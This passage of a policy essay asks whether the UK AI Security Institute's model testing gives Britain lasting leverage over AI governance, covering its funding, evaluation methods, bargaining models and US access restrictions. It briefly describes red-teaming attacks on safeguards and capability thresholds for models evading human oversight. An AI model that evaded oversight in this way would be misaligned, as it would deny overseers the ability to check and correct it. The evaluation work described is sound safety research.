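# AI testing expertise as a source of British leverage without frontier models

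## The AI Security Institute and the question of British leverage

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before release, and report their findings to the companies that built them and to ministers. No British-owned company builds such models. Britain's hopes of shaping the technology therefore depend partly on whether testing models without building them gives it enough bargaining power to keep a lasting say in how the world governs them.

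### Frontier models and non-frontier states

An AI model here means the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A developer makes one by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, until the network becomes good at producing useful answers and actions. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Because that level keeps rising, a testing body needs continued access to new models to stay useful. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for AISI from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, acknowledges that the term "frontier" is contested and uses it to mean the cutting edge of the field. The paper also allows the institute to examine narrower systems with a high potential for harm.

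A non-frontier state does not train frontier models, whether by choice, by agreement or for lack of means. Britain is one mainly because it lacks the means. OpenAI pulled out of a planned data-centre campus with the British firm Nscale, citing regulation and energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. A state-backed venture fund has invested in a few young British companies, including a new model developer, Ineffable Intelligence, but none has reached the frontier.

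Google DeepMind is based in London and works on Gemini, one of the leading families of models, but it belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent, which decides what to train and who may test the result. American restrictions on testing also seem to depend on who owns a developer rather than where it is based. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had earlier blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If that account is right, AISI needed Washington's consent to test Gemini even though DeepMind is based in London. DeepMind's presence does give Britain a pool of skilled people, and AISI has hired from it.

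### Origin and legal status

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that the technology was speeding up. Sunak recalled that the pace surprised even them. His government had announced a Frontier AI Taskforce that April, with an initial £100m in funding. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak made the Taskforce a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. On the second day of the summit, a number of countries and the leading companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, according to the institute's account of its approach to evaluations. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

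Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its work among other ministries. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and Cabinet and announced the change in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). In October, the AI Security Institute's home page still listed it as part of the abolished department.

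AISI has never been a regulator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the institute would not determine regulation, be responsible for release decisions or declare any system "safe". The department acknowledged in the same paper that the institute's work would depend on access to frontier systems. The leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access to their systems, but the government said only that it would seek the same for the new institute. A developer that refused access would at most be breaking a promise.

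It is unclear how much developers share with the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI claims on its website to have "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but not how they train their models. Whether AISI receives training information matters to anyone who hopes it could one day check what a developer is training.

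### Money, people and machines

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66m per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. Apart from senior leaders, these staff can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down far larger sums at AI companies. The New York Times compared the British government's total backing for the institute, £360m, with the roughly $10m that the American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to receive in 2026. This overstates the gap because the £360m is not a yearly sum. Britain's annual funding is still much larger, at about $88m to CAISI's $10m using the article's exchange rate.

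The Budget of 28 October 2026 allocated an additional £120m to AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing, research and technical standards, but does not give the period it covers. The sum would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, or increase it by about 60 per cent if spread over three.

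*We need to draw a line in the sand*, from 10 Downing Street, gives £500m as the Budget's total for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's share is about a quarter at most, though the total is easily mistaken for its budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade body techUK, lists some of the other items alongside AISI's £120m: £165m for biosecurity, £60m for a National Cyber Shield and £70m for a centre to find software vulnerabilities.

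AISI has priority access to national computers worth over £1.5bn, which it shares with other researchers. These belong to the AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, and to the government's exascale programme for still larger machines.

AISI has close links to the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence and cyber agency, and some of the staff also come from the agencies. The reason, according to the founding paper, is that tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. To judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help an attacker, a tester has to know what attackers find difficult. This knowledge is probably the part of AISI's expertise that a private firm would find hardest to copy. Its sensitivity also makes the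 work harder for outsiders to check, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The AI Security Institute described its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after its first year. Staff choose a model that they expect to match or beat the best existing ones, and the developer gives them access, before release if it agrees to. They run automated tests first. Some are sets of questions, with answers marked by another AI model using experts' guides. Others are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model uses software tools to try to find an item hidden in a target computer system. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking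 and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two rewording prompts by hand and inventing new attacks on the safeguards. If the model is much more capable than earlier ones, they do several weeks of full red-teaming, in which specialists probe it as a hostile user would. They sometimes also run a trial that compares people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search. Throughout, staff try to draw out the model's best performance, since a poor score may only reflect poor prompting, and compare it with the scores of humans or earlier models. They send the findings to the developer, which tries to fix the faults and reports back, and a version to ministers and the security agencies.

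The institute described these levels as an ideal that it was still working towards, and it thought the science too young for a test to certify that a model is safe. It therefore gives ministers advice, which can still be influential. On 30 November 2026 Burnham read out the conclusion of a letter from AISI to a committee of MPs. In it, the institute said it was highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that he wanted an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies, in response. The evidence behind the letter was only partly AISI's own. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the letter drew on data shared by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups, and many of the statistics came from the developers'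 self-assessments.

### Access, influence, leverage and a seat

Discussions of AISI tend to conflate four things. *Access* is permission to test a model. *Influence* means that someone acts differently because of the testers' findings, such as a developer fixing a safeguard. *Leverage* is the narrower ability to change what others do through something one can give them or withhold. A *governance seat* is a recognised role in making or applying rules.

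Access, influence and leverage can each exist without the others. A developer may grant access and ignore the findings. It may also act on them gladly because free, expert fault-finding is useful to it, in which case AISI has influence without having forced anything. Leverage depends on what the developer would lose if AISI withdrew, and so on its outside option, meaning what it gets if there is no deal. It would lose very little if it could hire an equally good tester the following week. It would lose much more if customers or regulators insisted on a certificate that only AISI could issue. When techUK welcomed the new funding, it praised the institute as a source of "technical expertise and influence", which is a fair description but a smaller claim than leverage.

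A governance seat also comes in degrees, and it helps to grade them by what it would take to remove Britain from the position.

| Step | What Britain has | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Being informed | Developers or other governments tell Britain what they know | They stop telling it |
| 2. Being consulted | The people who decide ask for a British view first, and may ignore it | They stop asking |
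| 3. Supplying evidence on which rules depend | A rule cannot operate without test results that Britain produces | The rule's makers rewrite it or name another tester |
| 4. Holding a vote or an inspection right | Britain can help to decide the outcome, or examine a model whether or not the developer likes it | Other parties break or amend the agreement |

Britain can lose its place in the first two steps quietly, through an unanswered email, but removing it from the third or fourth takes a deliberate act that others would notice.

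The founding paper placed AISI on the lower steps, with channels for exchanging information but no say over releases. Burnham's government wants a larger role for the institute. It has asked AI companies to work with AISI on new standards and promised to publish details for the G20 to discuss. Inc. Russia described the planned drafts as voluntary, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research and risk management. Even with such standards published, Britain would reach the third step only if a government, treaty or contract required results from AISI specifically, rather than from any competent tester.

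AISI's standing at home is also separate from its influence abroad. When a prime minister quotes its letter to MPs, the institute gains influence in Whitehall, but foreign governments and companies are not obliged to listen to it as a result.

### A test of durability

Britain's position may look secure in a friendly year and still not last. Any claim that it is lasting should hold up in three situations: a hostile administration in Washington, a developer refusing to cooperate, and equally good testers emerging elsewhere. The test should be whether Britain keeps its part in governing AI, since AISI could keep its staff and budget in all three situations even if nobody needed its results.

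The AI Security Institute (AISI) depends first on Washington, because most of the developers whose models it wants are American companies, and an American president can order or press them to shut foreigners out. The interruption that ended in October 2026 shows that this is a practical worry. If it were shut out, AISI could still test open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, because anyone with enough computing power can run them. AISI found that two recent open models performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Without American permission, it would still learn a good deal, but too late to give warnings before release, which are much of what it has to offer.

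A developer could avoid full testing without openly refusing it, by offering a shorter testing period, providing an earlier version of the model, or never releasing its best models. In its letter, as summarised by Inc. Russia, AISI warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models in-house for months before release and may never put some of them on the market. An arrangement based on testing before release would miss those models even if no company refused to take part. A legal duty to submit to testing would help, but it would help Britain less if the US government forbade the company to comply.

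Equally good testers elsewhere would hurt Britain by giving everyone else an alternative to it. Australia, Canada, France, Japan and several other countries have set up similar institutes, and Britain is helping some of them. AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. In May 2026 it agreed to share research and testing practice with its Australian counterpart, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, and Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This may well be good for safety and may spread British methods, but it also leaves fewer things that only Britain can do.

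## The case that testing expertise gives Britain lasting influence

People who think AISI can earn Britain a lasting part in governing AI tend to start with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that got to test the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, attribute this access to trust in the institute. If they are right, Britain earned its place through the quality of its testing and could expect to keep it as long as that quality lasts.

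### Who makes the case

Andy Burnham makes the broadest claim. In September 2026 he told reporters that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China gave it a unique chance to lead on AI, and that its expertise, including AISI's, could enable it to act as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Burnham wants an international agreement out of Britain's year chairing the G20, so he has good reason to talk up Britain's contribution. He was more modest in front of MPs in November, when he called AISI "a global asset" but said Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and described a "convening role" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

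Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, is even more guarded. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he told an audience at Imperial College London that weeks of work with Washington and the developers had preserved AISI's access to the newest models. That gives him a success to defend, but when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to the report carried by NDTV Profit.

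Liz Kendall gave the fullest official account of leverage while she was technology secretary and the minister responsible for AISI. In her speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), she said that a country that wants leverage must be "a keystone in the global tech architecture", and she praised AISI as one of Britain's world-leading strengths. But she named two routes to leverage, backing British AI companies and working with other middle powers, and placed AISI's work under the second. Her department's press release, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, similarly proposes that Britain become so crucial in a few fields that nobody could cut it out, listing research, companies, computing power, skills and infrastructure. Kendall therefore makes a stronger case that Britain should want to be indispensable than that testing makes it so.

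Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, is the most prominent supporter from industry, though accounts of his remarks to the BBC differ. Bloomberg reported that he called Britain the best nation to lead on global regulation. Reuters reported only that he said it was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). Microsoft has an interest in predictable rules, and Smith had already complained that American policy amounted to regulation without clear or complete rules (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*).

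Several commentators go further than the ministers. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), concludes that London is for now the best place for an independent review of a dangerous model. She holds a Google-branded fellowship at CEPA, and AISI tests Google's models, although her views are her own. Olson (2026) argues in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Britain is better placed than the United States to provide the government oversight that AI lacks. The newsletter writer tomsmilton says in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that founding AISI gave Britain "international leverage", and cites its access to Mythos as proof.

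### The argument step by step

None of them sets out the whole argument, but their claims fit together into a chain.

| Step | What would have to be true | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Few governments can test frontier models well | The skill is scarce and will stay scarce | Another state's institute regularly finds the same faults just as early |
| Developers gain from a competent tester with classified knowledge | AISI finds things that a company's own staff and private testers miss | Developers ignore the findings, or get equally good ones elsewhere |
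| Developers therefore grant access, and Britain learns what other states do not know | The gain outweighs the delay and the risk of leaks, and nobody stops the developer from sharing | A developer that values the tests withholds a model anyway |
| People who write rules need that knowledge | Published results and the companies' own reports are not enough | A government writes a workable rule without British evidence |
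| They would rather get it from Britain than from a superpower | Rival states accept a British result as fair | A major power dismisses a result because it is British |

There is good evidence that Britain's testing expertise is scarce for now. Britain told the UN Security Council, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025), that AISI had more dedicated researchers than any comparable body. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that it owed its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. Another state could copy all of these, but not quickly. AISI counted ten equivalents by the end of its first year, but opening an institute is much easier than staffing one with people who can break a frontier model's safeguards.

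The evidence that developers benefit is stronger. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them, according to CEPA. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, told The New York Times that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". The companies have their own skilled attackers, but they lack AISI's classified knowledge.

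This mutual benefit has led to voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of "only a handful" of organisations to have had both Mythos and Anthropic's later model Fable before release. Access has nonetheless been interrupted once already, in September 2026, so a developer's wish to have its model tested was evidently not enough to guarantee it.

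*Reflections on AISI*, by the institute's departing chief scientist, describes the institute's influence on people who write rules. In his first days there, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of promises about severe risks that leading AI companies made in 2024. *Reflections on AISI* also says that the Mythos results were widely read in other governments and that much more of the institute's influence is out of sight, though outsiders cannot verify this last claim. Allied governments also ask openly for British help. An agreement of October 2026 pairs Canada's research strengths with British testing expertise and commits the two countries to work on compatible security standards, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

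### Britain as "honest broker"

The last step in the chain is for Britain to act as what Burnham calls an honest broker, a go-between whom all sides trust because it gains nothing by favouring one of them. At the UN General Assembly he offered Britain in this role to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. His reasons were largely diplomatic. In the passage quoted by Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he said Britain is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU and works with China, India and Brazil. His other reasons, reported in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, were Britain's seat on the Security Council and its membership of the Commonwealth and the Pacific trade pact known as CPTPP.

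Britain would still have all of those relationships if AISI closed tomorrow, and a good host can bring governments together without owning a laboratory. Testing expertise matters for a more ambitious role, in which Britain also supplies facts that the parties can agree on. Governments need this because, as CEPA points out, they do not want to rely on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. Britain has no frontier developer to protect, which could make its test results more believable than American or Chinese ones.

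Britain's closeness to Washington, however, is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. Bradley calls the partnership with the American government "very robust" and attributes this to Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Bradley can imagine Britain warning China about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but China could welcome such a warning and still refuse to let British test results decide what its own companies may release.

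Britain has some self-interest here too. One principle Burnham put to MPs was that independent experts should be able to check developers, possibly from inside their laboratories. AISI would be an obvious candidate to supply those experts, so Britain would be brokering a rule it stood to gain from. The rule could still be a good one, but other governments will notice Britain's interest in it.

A broker also needs parties who want a deal. Hours before Burnham spoke, Donald Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the call, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Norway and Finland had organised it, so Britain is not the only middle-sized country able to convene others. Burnham's proposed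 "Manchester Compact" would need the consent of both superpowers and the industry, according to a Politico analysis reported in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

### From access to dependence

The chain is weakest in two places, and the first comes after a developer has opened its model to AISI. If AISI threatened to stop testing a company's models unless it did something Britain wanted, the company could turn to the American government's centre or to private testers such as METR, a research institute in Berkeley, and Apollo Research, a London firm that studies deception by AI models. These may not match AISI's expertise on biological weapons, but the company could still release its model. AISI would lose its access to frontier models, and ministers would lose the warnings it gives them. If AISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it also could not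 decently withhold that finding from the developer as a bargaining chip. Both sides would know all this, so the threat would not be very convincing.

The best reply is that developers need AISI's credibility more than its help in finding faults. When Anthropic declared Mythos too dangerous to release, sceptics could have taken this for advertising. AISI then tested the model and confirmed that it had serious hacking abilities. A private firm paid by Anthropic would have found it harder to settle the matter.

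If customers came to insist on AISI's verdict, there would be visible signs, such as a bank refusing to buy a model until AISI had reported on it, or a developer postponing a release to wait for the report. CEPA writes that governments, industry and researchers "depend on" AISI's evaluations of more than 30 models, but gives no such example. The GPT-5 repairs show that OpenAI listened to AISI, but not that it would have faced consequences for refusing.

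### From being useful to having a say

The other weak point is the step from supplying knowledge to taking part in the decision. For the Seoul Commitments, officials wanted AISI's scientist to make sure that the technical details were right, while the companies decided what they were willing to promise. On the scale of governance seats set out earlier, this counts as being consulted.

Other governments can also adopt the useful parts of Britain's approach without giving Britain a role. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that resembled the British approach. This may be the most consequential influence AISI has had, but an American system built on British ideas would have American testers, and Britain would get no vote in it. Kendall told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us" to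 learn from AISI, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), but countries that learn to test models well themselves will need Britain less.

Optimists can answer that whoever defines the measurements has a say, even without a formal role. A rule against dangerous models has to specify what counts as dangerous. AISI wrote after its first year that it was working with partners on thresholds for abilities such as helping with chemical and biological weapons or evading human oversight. If governments adopted those thresholds, their rules would include British judgements that would be awkward to remove. This is probably the most promising way for Britain to turn its usefulness into a lasting role. It still wouldn't guarantee Britain a place at later meetings, which could change the thresholds without consulting it. Bradley himself doubts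 that any single outside tester could set global standards.

### The argument from cost

Even modest influence might be good value. If a frontier developer spends, for illustration, $10bn a year on computing, AISI's entire annual budget of about $88m would cover about three days of it, or about 16 days if the developer spends $2bn. On either figure, examining frontier models is within the means of a middle-sized state that could not afford to build them.

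The comparison does not show that testing gives Britain much influence. AISI's work is cheap partly because others bear the larger costs: developers pay to create the models, separate public budgets pay for the supercomputers, and the intelligence agencies spent decades acquiring the knowledge that AISI draws on. If a developer withdrew its model, AISI could not afford to replace it. The low cost also weakens the claim that the expertise is scarce, because France, Japan or Canada could spend the same amount if they chose to. They would have more trouble acquiring AISI's record and contacts, which took three years to build.

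A British minister deciding where to spend more money has to compare AISI with the British AI companies and hardware that the government is also funding. The £1.6bn going into them would fund AISI at its present rate for about 24 years. Cavanaugh and Singer hope that such companies will give Britain something to offer the United States and China in return for access to their AI. A chip that American developers could not do without would give Britain much more leverage than a test report that they merely find helpful. But the £1.6bn may never produce that chip, whereas AISI already has the attention of the companies and governments that Britain wants to influence.

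## The case that the influence depends on American permission

Sceptics can accept that AISI tests models very well and still object that Washington can end the institute's access with a request, while Britain has nothing of similar weight to take away in return. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior American official justified this to Politico by saying "they're American companies". That reason would apply however good AISI's testing was.

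### Something to withhold

A threat by AISI to stop testing would be weak, because developers could release their models anyway. The companies have much more power over AISI than it has over them. If they stopped sharing their models with it, AISI would lose its early knowledge of the strongest closed models, which is most of what sets it apart from a good university laboratory.

Herman Narula, who runs the British AI company Improbable, made a broader version of this point in February 2025, when Keir Starmer's government was courting the Trump administration. He said the Americans mainly wanted access to the British market and asked what else they needed Britain for, according to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’*. Britain could in principle close its market, but that would deprive its own companies and hospitals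 of the best tools, so this threat is not very convincing either.

Some British officials share the worry. When Anthropic did not submit its Mythos 5.1 model to AISI, officials told the Financial Times that this pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A government source said national security officials feared the start of a trend in which AISI would no longer get the most advanced models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Access resumed in October, so the worst of these fears did not come true at that point.

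### The "kill switch"

Parliament has debated losing the use of AI as well as the chance to test it. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told MPs that the ban had proved "there is actually a kill switch" (transcript in Beyond the Vote, *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, 2026). Her committee said the episode exposed "shortcomings" in a British approach that partly relies on alliances, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*.

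Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode somewhat encouraging because Anthropic had been unable to cut off only foreigners. But he warned that the United States could use access to AI as leverage, according to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. His reassurance does not extend to AISI, because a developer can refuse a model to one institute without affecting American customers.

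Washington may not need to make threats to influence British AI policy. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that middle powers' anxiety about access to frontier technology has weakened their appetite for strict rules. They note that Starmer's government promised to regulate AI, then concentrated on securing American investment and aligning British business conditions more closely with America's. If they are right, dependence on American technology affects British policy even when AISI gets every model it asks for.

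This is difficult to prove, since Starmer's ministers also wanted economic growth for its own sake. Burnham's ministers have been less cautious. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that on the day news broke of AISI's restored access, Narayan was preparing a speech arguing that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. The speech would publicly contradict Washington just after Britain had won a favour from it.

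### A bargaining example

The terms of a deal depend on what each side could do without one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose British testing is worth 10 to the American side, meaning the developers and the White House together, and 6 to Britain. Without a deal, the American side still gets 8, because other testers exist, and Britain gets 1. Suppose also that a deal gives each side what it would have had without one plus half the joint gain, a common simplification in bargaining theory.

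The deal is worth 16 in total. Without it, the American side would get 8 and Britain 1, so the deal adds 7, which they split equally. The American side ends up with 11.5 and Britain with 4.5. Testing alone would give Britain 6, so it has to concede 1.5 in some other form, perhaps by accepting a later place in the queue or softening a law that American companies dislike.

| Illustrative case | American outside option | British outside option | American side gets | Britain gets | Britain's side payment |
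|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other testers are good | 8 | 1 | 11.5 | 4.5 | Concedes 1.5 |
| Other testers are poor | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 6.5 | Can ask for 0.5 |
| Britain has a better alternative | 8 | 3 | 10.5 | 5.5 | Concedes 0.5 |

British testing is equally valuable in all three cases, and only the alternatives to it differ. Britain gains half a point for each point that its own outside option rises or the American one falls. With these values, Britain has to make a concession whenever the American outside option exceeds its own by more than 4 points.

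Better testing does not necessarily help Britain. Suppose AISI invents a method that makes its testing worth 12 to the American side instead of 10, then publishes it. American testers can now use the method too, so the American outside option rises from 8 to 10. The joint gain is still 7 and Britain still gets 4.5, so the whole improvement goes to the Americans. This is a problem for an institute that gives away its testing software, though doing so may make the world safer.

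The model treats the developers and the White House as one party, although a company may want a test that the government forbids. It leaves out alliance politics: Washington might help AISI for the sake of an intelligence partner, or cut it off over an unrelated trade dispute. It also leaves out reputation, though a developer that shut out a respected tester might look as if it had something to hide. And it describes a single interaction, whereas AISI and the developers deal with each other again whenever a new AI model appears.

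### Building British capability

One could conclude from the sceptics' premise that Britain should build more AI itself, so that it has a better alternative if the United States withholds access. Narayan planned to argue in October that Britain must develop more technology to have a greater say over AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. *24 months*, from the newsletter UK Sovereign AI, counts AISI among the country's strengths but similarly says that Britain must shape the change or have it imposed "without a say".

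Supporters of British models disagree about how much to build. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, warned in October 2026 that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little power to shape the technology. It proposed exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, startups and public services, while keeping access to the best foreign systems (Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty*, 2026). George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, also wants British models, but smaller ones, because he doubts Britain can match the funding of the largest laboratories (UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*).

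The technology secretary was more ambitious in July. Onwurah told MPs that the minister would like Britain to have its own capability in parts of AI including frontier models, chips and computing power. Developing frontier models would make Britain a frontier state, which an international agreement limiting frontier training might not allow. Computing capacity and smaller models would probably fit such an agreement more easily.

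Computing power is a weakness even where the machines are in Britain. Robert Trager and Amro Awad, two Oxford researchers, told MPs that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026)). Foreign cloud companies manage most of the machines remotely, through software called a "control plane". Awad warned that servers on British soil could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access. In a Commons debate in March, an MP pointed out that the US government can also cut British companies off from cloud services and AI tools by adding them to its "entity list", a trade blacklist (Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026)).

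The main objection is cost. Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI* compares the £6bn ($8.1bn) that investors had pledged for British AI infrastructure with the $700bn that four American companies would probably spend on capital investment in 2026, about 86 times as much. Trager and Awad accept that no middle power is likely to reach the frontier alone, and propose a consortium with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

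A consortium would spread the cost but might not escape American control. Brookings says that Washington could respond by putting conditions on chip licences or using security relationships to discourage members. It cites a draft State Department letter that says members of Pax Silica, the American-led pact on AI supply chains, cannot also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters reported the letter in August but could not establish whether the department would send it. The consortium would also probably need American chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American law.

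Even a successful British model would not replace AISI's access to American models if that were lost. It could keep a hospital's software running if Washington cut off American services, but AISI could not use it to find out what the next Mythos was able to do. Building models would help the testers less directly. They could study how training works, which American developers do not show them, and ministers might have something else to trade for test access. Both benefits are plausible but would take years, and funding a British model mainly to protect AISI would be an expensive way to do it.

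### Accepting a junior role

Another conclusion is that Britain should stop trying to match American capability, accept that Washington will decide who sees the models, and bargain for the best terms it can get. Politicians are unlikely to campaign openly for a junior role, but British policy came close to one in February 2025. In one week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an AI declaration that about 60 states had approved at a Paris summit, and renamed AISI, dropping bias and free speech from its concerns. Cronicaweb reports that, as Trump began a trade war, some people thought aligning with American AI priorities might spare Britain in other areas. Peter Mandelson, then the ambassador in Washington, said his main policy would be to bring the two countries' technology sectors together and keep them ahead of China.

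A policy of depending on America would let Britain keep using and testing the best models without paying to build them. Britain might also get better terms than its neighbours. *Europe 2031*, an essay by AI experts, suggests that Brexit's biggest advantage may be that Britain can "broker bilateral AI deals with Washington more easily" (quoted in the Hindustan Times). In *Britain Doesn’t Need a $1 Trillion Company; It Needs a Trillion-dollar System*, Sackley (2025) attacks the policy but concedes that hosting American infrastructure gives London some leverage over Paris, Berlin and Brussels. Key (2026) observes in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Britain already has experience of such dependence, because its Trident nuclear weapons rely heavily on American technical support and political backing.

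Sackley objects that America keeps control of the models' parameters, the timing of updates and the rules on safety. "Britain can host, but it cannot steer," he writes. The events of 2026 support him. Britain had been aligning itself with Washington for more than a year and a half when the White House asked developers to withhold their models from AISI. Its concessions had not given it secure access. Narula expected that a useful offer to the United States would require further concessions, including looser rules on training data and less rigorous data protection.

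As the junior partner, Britain could reduce this risk by bargaining for specific promises, such as letting AISI test alongside the American centre instead of after it, a minimum testing period before each release, and notice before any change. But a future president could break these promises too. And if Britain kept quiet about American policy in exchange for them, other governments would have less reason to trust it as the honest broker that Burnham wants it to be.

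### Cooperation without a threat

Optimists can reply that this argument puts too much weight on threats, since people often keep cooperating because it is useful and they are used to it. In the same period that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Each developer will also have another model to test before long, so a company that stops working with AISI over one release risks losing its help with the next.

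The American reversal in October fits this view, since there is no public sign that Britain threatened anything to obtain it. Narayan told reporters that Britain's long-standing relationship with the United States was built on trust, according to The Indian Express. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that in his speech he gave some of the credit to a summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. Few other countries' testing institutes have royal support of this kind.

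Being useful might also help an AISI later. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments respond best to a crisis when they can draw on existing institutions and expertise, and they want AI institutes to have formal powers to respond to one. In a crisis, an AISI that had stayed close to the developers might acquire authority that it could never have negotiated otherwise.

Sceptics can still reply that Washington decided to restore access. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that developers are now free to share models with AISI without running afoul of the administration. The reversal does not oblige them to. Habit and usefulness make cooperation more likely to resume after an interruption, but they give Britain no power to prevent the next one. Trident is probably the best example of British dependence on the United States that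 has lasted through many changes of president. Unlike AISI's access, which rests on voluntary agreements with companies, Trident rests on an agreement between the two governments, signed in 1963 for the earlier Polaris missile and later extended.

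## The case for securing the influence through law and standards

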